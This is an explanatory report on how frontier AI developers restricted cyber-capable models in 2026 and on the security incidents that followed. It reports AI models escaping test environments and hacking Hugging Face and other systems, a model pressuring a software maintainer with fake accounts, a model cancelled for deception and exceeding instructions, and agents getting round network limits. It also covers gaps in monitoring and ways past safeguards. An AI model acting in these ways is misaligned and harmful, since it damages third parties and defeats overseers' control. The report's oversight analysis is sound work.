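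OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2 in stages, from smallest to largest, and let anyone download each one. Developers now usually release a model to some users before others and keep the weights on their own servers, so they can also revoke access.

### The layers between a user and a model

Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically combine several protections. The first is often an identity check. Individuals who want OpenAI's models to help with more security work can submit a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Approved users also face limits on what they can do. According to OpenAI's help page, an organisation approved for GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for security work, must send its requests from approved internet addresses and may not share its access with customers.

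Filters, usually separate AI systems called classifiers, then check requests and answers, and can block a request or send it elsewhere. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the filters sent some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also limits what users can do with it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models complied with advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, complied with 1.5% under ordinary access and 2.0% under a vetted tier that removes the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, complied with 95%. Vetting a user therefore changes little for the riskiest requests unless the company also gives that user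 a different model.

Developers monitor accounts to catch harm that is visible only across many requests, since each step of a hacking campaign can look innocent. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for this purpose. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has caught several attacks only by comparing requests over time. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but such a report can't show how much misuse the company missed.

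All these layers also hinder honest users. A request to find flaws in code may be worded the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and it later retrained the biology filter to block fewer harmless requests. The companies created their programmes for vetted users largely because filters can't identify who is making a request.

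### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to fix important software first.

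Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, and to run test attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

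A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but broader filters. From then on, Anthropic depended on those filters to keep public users from accessing the model's dangerous abilities.

On 12 June, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen only a narrow weakness that exposed minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every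 model with such a weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

The government's voluntary review gives officials no power to block a launch, but they used export controls to force a model off the market three days after its release. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a transparent process set out in law, with decisions based on technical facts.

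The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company also let business customers run the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs. This gives customers some of the model's benefits without open-ended access to it.

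The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened applications for three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, and individual researchers can apply for the lowest (*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*, 2026, in Korean). In six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 partners to accepting applications from individuals.

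The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still open only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so ordinary users seem to lose little outside the restricted subjects.

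### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began by offering milder permissions to a wider group. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), it announced that security workers could verify their identity so that its models' safeguards would interrupt legitimate work less often. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme. OpenAI expected many providers to offer capable models, some with published weights, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

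On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse software without the source code. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. However, OpenAI gave the new model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Willison noted that they had to make a further application, and doubted that this was very different from Anthropic's approach.

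GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May for defenders of critical infrastructure. It was more permissive than the general GPT-5.5 but not meant to be significantly more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that even trusted users would be blocked from activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malware. In June OpenAI let security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products, and it said it had partnerships with countries including Japan, Germany and Australia, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

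In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and test attacks. From 1 September, individual members had to log in with hardware security keys. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, first to a selected group within Daybreak Red, and rates its hacking ability as Critical. The model produced working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

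The terms at the end of November were as follows:

| Tier | Who can get it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Monitoring, responding to attacks, analysing malware |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Includes existing Glasswing members | Work that needs the fewest blocks |
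| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Advanced security tests and research into flaws |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Finding flaws and proving that attackers could exploit them |

Each new tier widened OpenAI's programme, but individuals now have less access to the strongest models. In August, OpenAI described both tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as open to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, and Blue alone does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. An individual defender who passes every check therefore gets the same filtering on that model as any other customer. Growing danger is a plausible reason, since Astra was OpenAI's first model to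 reach the Critical level, but the restriction is hard to reconcile with the company's April statement about who gets to defend themselves.

### Copying a model through its answers

Developers that rely on vetting and filters also have to deal with distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The rival can reproduce some of that model's abilities for much less than the original developer spent. The copy need not include the original's filters, and the rival decides who may use it.

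Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic now counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and noticeably improves the model trained on them at coding, hacking or biology. A company that examines each account separately could easily miss an attack of that size.

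Besides looking for linked accounts, a company can make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Much of the value of those answers is in the steps the model writes out before reaching a result. Anthropic shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and has a smaller model shorten some of the remarks Fable 5 makes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking when the defences were on, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

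Developers disagree about how much distillation to prevent. In July, Microsoft organised an open letter that defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. It was signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and later OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The positions can be compatible, because a developer may distil its own model, or another developer's with permission. But when a customer and a rival collecting data both send ordinary questions, no technical test can tell them apart.

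### A filter that was off for eleven months

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, as part of its ASL-3 protections. In August 2026 it disclosed that, from the start until April 2026, these filters had not worked for about 50,000 contractors who talked to its models and rated their answers for training. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

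A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have caught, so staff received no warnings. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even attackers in its less capable category.

After finding the fault, Anthropic had an AI model search the saved conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, although it depends on the search having flagged the right conversations.

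Anthropic also missed the problem in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, because it did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its February risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low", and says it now thinks other unknown faults of this kind are more likely. In April, Anthropic also learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to its models for several weeks. For about two of those weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to some 50 organisations.

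Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But during those eleven months, an outsider who read its policies and much of its own staff would have concluded that the filters were on. An auditor would have had to send test requests through every route to the model, including the contractors' platforms, to discover otherwise.

### Who should choose the defenders?

Limited release has given defenders a head start. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws of all kinds by October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). These totals overstate the protection, though, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it. Anthropic said in June that the main delays were now in checking, reporting and patching what its models found.

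The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives one security blogger's opinion, not a measurement, that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, was already as capable as Mythos 5 and freely available. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months, while Anthropic has written that securing the world's software might take years. Restricting access can help defenders fix the most important systems first, but it probably won't give them time to fix most of the others.

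In the meantime, Anthropic decides who benefits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) described the original Glasswing as limited to "a few major technology companies". The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so they gained a tool that competitors outside the programme lacked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also partners, and their cloud services sell access to the model. Anthropic had a defensible reason for choosing these partners, since billions of people rely on their software. But a company could use the same process to reward its business allies, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

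Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. At that point, about 200 organisations had been offered them. Anthropic's October tiers and OpenAI's identity checks narrow this gap. Letting security vendors use the models for their clients also helps, because a small hospital is unlikely to have staff who could use Mythos directly. But the hospital then depends on a vendor that the AI company has approved.

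The companies' safety frameworks do little to settle who gets access. Hacking is not among the four threats that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers, so the policy did not require the restrictions on Mythos and would not stop Anthropic from lifting them. OpenAI's framework does cover hacking, but The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that it governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. Applicants rejected by either company have no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic suggested in April that a third-party organisation, with members from business and government, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also publish the criteria for access and hear appeals, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide who gets access.

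## What the security incidents of 2026 showed about company practice

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Identity checks and filters restrict a developer's customers, but this security failure, one of the most serious of the year, began in the developer's own tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, describe what the company's staff noticed and when.

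| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the tests, but on-call responders advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After a system failure, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
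| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

### How OpenAI missed the early signs

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It told the public two days after the 19 July alert, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. But the alert came nearly eight weeks after the first signs, and 22 days after on-call staff advised that a test could continue.

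Some employees had the relevant information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not realise how significant it was that models in separate tests were communicating. Staff repaired the damaged system, the tests resumed, and within about a day the models were back on the internet.

OpenAI also had a suitable monitoring system that it wasn't using on these tests. The system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI was using it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how well the system would do in future incidents, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

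The company had deliberately switched off some safeguards because a test of a model's full hacking ability has to let the model try. This doesn't explain the missing monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered the models' scores.

The incident may not have broken OpenAI's written safety policy. The policy required OpenAI to halt development only of Critical models, and the first of those, Astra, was not involved. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

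The damage was limited. The models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a small amount of private data. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Still, most plans for protecting model weights assume the thief is an outsider or an employee, whereas here the intruders were models the company itself was running.

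### How much outsiders could check

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, work on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). This was more access than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the models' attack but not the staff's decisions in May, June and early July or the response after 19 July.

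Redwood Research adds that OpenAI removed some important information from the reviewers' account, and that checking OpenAI's report was outside their task. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes.

That history is fairly candid. OpenAI clearly admitted a mistake in the shorter account, where it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have".

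Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep told Muncaster (*OpenAI*, 2026) that people, not the AI, had lowered the guardrails and decided to continue "after the warning signs started flashing".

### The staff warnings

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from 29 September, describes e-mails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

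The New York Times saw the messages, so the story doesn't rest on the employees' memories alone. OpenAI's own report also supports their main complaint, confirming that the monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the attack. The role of release pressure is less certain, because the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The executives may have been writing about tests of other models.

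Outside security researchers told the newspaper that they had found flaws in OpenAI's systems in recent months. Some flaws let them read employees' internal messages, and others would have exposed the company's code and users' ChatGPT chats. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts immediately when outside researchers report a flaw. He also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its security work faster, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. His claim that OpenAI acts immediately is hard to reconcile with what the researchers described.

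Employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday security decisions. Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI on the day the investigation appeared. The internal team promised in the accord could face the same pressure to finish tests on time.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. They argued that weak controls could let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive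 conference room, and several former employees said they weren't surprised.

OpenAI disputes this criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). The five sources are anonymous, and people who leave a company or speak to reporters about it may be unusually critical. But their account of the company's priorities resembles the executives' reply in the e-mails, which reporters saw.

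On 9 October, the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed three researchers who accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said the reason was a "breach of trust". Even if the company had good grounds, other employees could reasonably conclude that criticism is risky and stay silent. The public would then lose one of its few sources of information about what happens inside a developer.

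### Similar incidents at other organisations

According to 杨, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their most capable systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. A British government body had a similar problem. The table does not include the Hugging Face attack.

| Who ran the tests | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
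| OpenAI | An unreleased model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code; OpenAI paused the model | 20 July |
| Anthropic | Models hacked real systems during tests before release | By late August |
| Meta | Models hacked real systems during tests before release | By late August |
| Google | An advanced system left its test environment and attacked other computers | By late September |
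| UK AI Security Institute | In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer; the institute reported no harm | Investigation published in October |

The British case, described in the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), is a useful comparison because the institute had no product to launch. It ran the test with internet access and without cyber safeguards. Commercial pressure can make a company less careful, but a tester without it can also underestimate what a model will do.

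After OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training in August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models have hacked real systems during tests, so it can't claim that its guardrails always work, even though its incidents may have been less serious than OpenAI's.

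The delay before disclosure also varies widely. OpenAI went public two days after its final alert about the Hugging Face attack, while Anthropic took about four months to disclose that its biological weapons filters had been off for contractors. OpenAI had less choice because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. A company can wait much longer without being questioned if its mistake has harmed nobody outside it.

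### The changes OpenAI made

OpenAI's new measures address most of the weaknesses it identified. The company told reporters that the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because Astra's hacking ability also called for stronger protection (Fortune, 2026). The incident therefore only partly explains the changes.

OpenAI now runs risky code in more isolated environments, with separate barriers around each test and around the wider group of machines. It designed them so that a single failure should not open a path to the internet or other internal networks. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack these barriers regularly and find weak points.

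OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work uses to run the models, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to monitor less.

Under its new rule, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, whereas in June a test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the attack developed over several days, but it may be too slow for a more capable model.

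To make responsibility clearer, OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules address the failure to pass on the warning from May, but in August OpenAI said much of this work was still to come.

OpenAI also locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Some security analysts recommend that companies keep a complete inventory of internal models, which would help them avoid such surprises.

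On 2 November OpenAI announced a further round of security work with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The changes are substantial, and some take OpenAI time and computing power. No law required the company to make all of them in this form, so the case shows that a developer can tighten its practices voluntarily. But OpenAI made these changes after its models had attacked another company, although two employees had raised the monitoring problem months earlier.

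### Why a company that discloses more can look worse

A single well-documented case can prove that a control failed. The events of July showed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all its dangerous tests, and that its staff did not always stop a test when a serious warning appeared. Individual cases can't show how often such failures happen, because outsiders don't know how many tests ran without trouble or how many failures went unnoticed.

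Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, notices eight and publishes all eight. Another has 40, notices 10 and publishes two. A reader who counts public reports will think the second developer is four times safer, although it had four times as many incidents.

OpenAI has had more than ten known incidents, the most of any developer, according to 杨. In some of them, its models tried to break into organisations' systems, including a US government agency's website, without being told to. The higher count could mean that OpenAI is less careful than its rivals, that it looks harder for problems, or that it publishes more of what it finds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, blames poor controls and careless training, but doesn't think other developers are much better.

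Openness also carries risks for a company. Most of the evidence critics now use against OpenAI came from its own disclosures, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company days before it published its full report. A rival that saw this would have good reason to publish less.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. If every developer had to count incidents by the same rules, a careful company would no longer look worse for keeping better records.

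## How fast models are released, and when companies have paused

The security failures of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. How much those pauses mattered depends partly on how fast the companies had been releasing models before.

### Flagship releases since 2023

The table shows when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced their flagship models. A flagship here is the first model of each new version that was presented as at least matching the developer's previous best, either overall or at a major type of task such as reasoning. Previews count, but later models with the same version number don't.

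| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (6 November) | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September) | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
| Anthropic | Claude (14 March), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 November) | Claude 3 (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |
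| Google | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 December) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 December) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |

These dates produce the following median gaps, in days. Each gap counts towards the year of the later release.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 237 | 156 | 97 |
| Anthropic | 126 | 106 | 81 |
| Google | 210 | 186 | 171 |
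| All gaps together | 172 | 115 | 97 |

The typical wait for a company's next flagship fell from almost six months to just over three. The gap shrank every year at every company, though the figures for single companies are rough because some are based on only one or two gaps. Defining "flagship" differently would also change the figures a little. Counting Claude Opus 4.5, which shared its number with an earlier model, would lower the 2025 figure for all three companies from 97 days to 92. Some of the newer releases were smaller steps, so a shorter gap doesn't prove that capabilities grew faster.

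The list is harder to extend into 2026, because one version number may now cover several models, and one model may have both a restricted and a public form. Anthropic's most capable line went from Mythos Preview on 7 April to Mythos 5.2 by 9 November, with two versions in between, for an average of 72 days between releases, although Anthropic restricted these models to vetted users.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). The next top model to reach the public, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Between the two Astra releases, OpenAI halted training for eleven days and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Even so, the releases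 were at most 88 days apart, less than the company's median gap in 2025.

### How long companies test

A company can test one model while it trains the next, so the time between releases doesn't show how much testing each model gets, and developers seldom publish that information. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months to do it, and that testing revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months.

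OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident it had checked its models for catastrophic risks. Automation can shorten a test made up of thousands of standard questions, but it helps less when an expert has to think of a new way to misuse the model, try it, and investigate any strange results.

Safety documents sometimes came late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published the first report on its safety tests 22 days later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model before launch. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations are defensible, but accepting them lets a company label a model "experimental" or "not frontier" and release it before outsiders can read about its dangers.

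OpenAI significantly sped up its vetting of new models over the several years to August 2026 as competition grew, according to Shepparton News. It has also added checks, including an alignment test, introduced for Astra, that a model must pass before even staff may use it.

Astra is also a rare case in which the time between a risk finding and release is known. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it released the model four weeks later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations during that time. The company was still building some of the safeguards, so testers had less than four weeks with the finished version.

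When OpenAI tested whether users could trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own training, leaving the outer filters and monitors to stop it.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

The table lists the main halts and the one cancelled release. Most of them involve reinforcement learning.

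| Company | What it stopped | How long | Trigger | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | New safety and security requirements in place |
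| Anthropic | High-risk training environments and some hacking tests, for unreleased models | Several weeks for the training | Its models' unauthorised actions in tests | Real-time monitoring and better-protected test environments |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent that got round its network limits | Confidence in additional safeguards |
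| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Deception and overstepping of instructions in tests | None |

### OpenAI's first halt

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

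OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks. It disclosed the halt only on 18 August and did not answer when Shepparton News asked for the start date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the halt to July. If that is right, the halt started before OpenAI had any finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also wrote in a post on 1 September that the two weeks followed the incident. Its written policy called for a halt when a model became too dangerous, but the company seems to have first stopped because its models had already broken into someone else's computers.

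Under the policy, OpenAI on 7 August paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

The largest training run stayed on hold longest. OpenAI first trained smaller models and tested their behavior and the new safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it officially classified Astra as Critical after all, the level that called for a halt, but by then it had already decided that the reason for halting was gone. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

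OpenAI had some evidence for that. It built a test with decoys, based on the hardest tasks from the July incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never attacked them. But OpenAI designed the test, trained the model and decided what result was good enough, and a model that passes a test based on a past incident can still fail in a new way.

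Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that customer products stayed online and other research continued during the pause. She describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". Experts who spoke to Forlini's magazine estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay probably cost OpenAI far more, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

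### Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its halt, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The company argued that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had long been the more publicly cautious of the two.

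Both companies thought that a developer should stop if its safeguards were too weak for its models. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were too weak, at least for a few weeks, and Altman, its chief executive, also said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Both companies may have been right, since each was judging its own safeguards and models.

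Anthropic's argument depends on its safeguards running. The same month, the company disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for its contractors for eleven months. Having just found that gap, it has good reason to doubt a conclusion that holds only "if we follow our safeguards".

On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped some training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had halted higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside hacking tests of such models. It had also briefly stopped its in-house tests. Anthropic did this in response to incidents it had disclosed in late July, so some of this work was probably still on hold when it published its argument against pausing.

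That isn't quite a contradiction, because the August argument was about stopping work on a model, and stopping selected training environments until they have better monitoring is a much narrower step. But to readers who compared the two companies in mid-August, it looked as if only one had paused, when both had stopped some reinforcement learning for similar reasons.

By 1 September Anthropic had resumed most of the training, though some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security conditions before returning to its usual work. Those moves began in April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), so the July incidents can't explain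 all of them.

### Model 2 and the limits of holding back a release

Anthropic's August report also revealed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was the more capable. Anthropic considered it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

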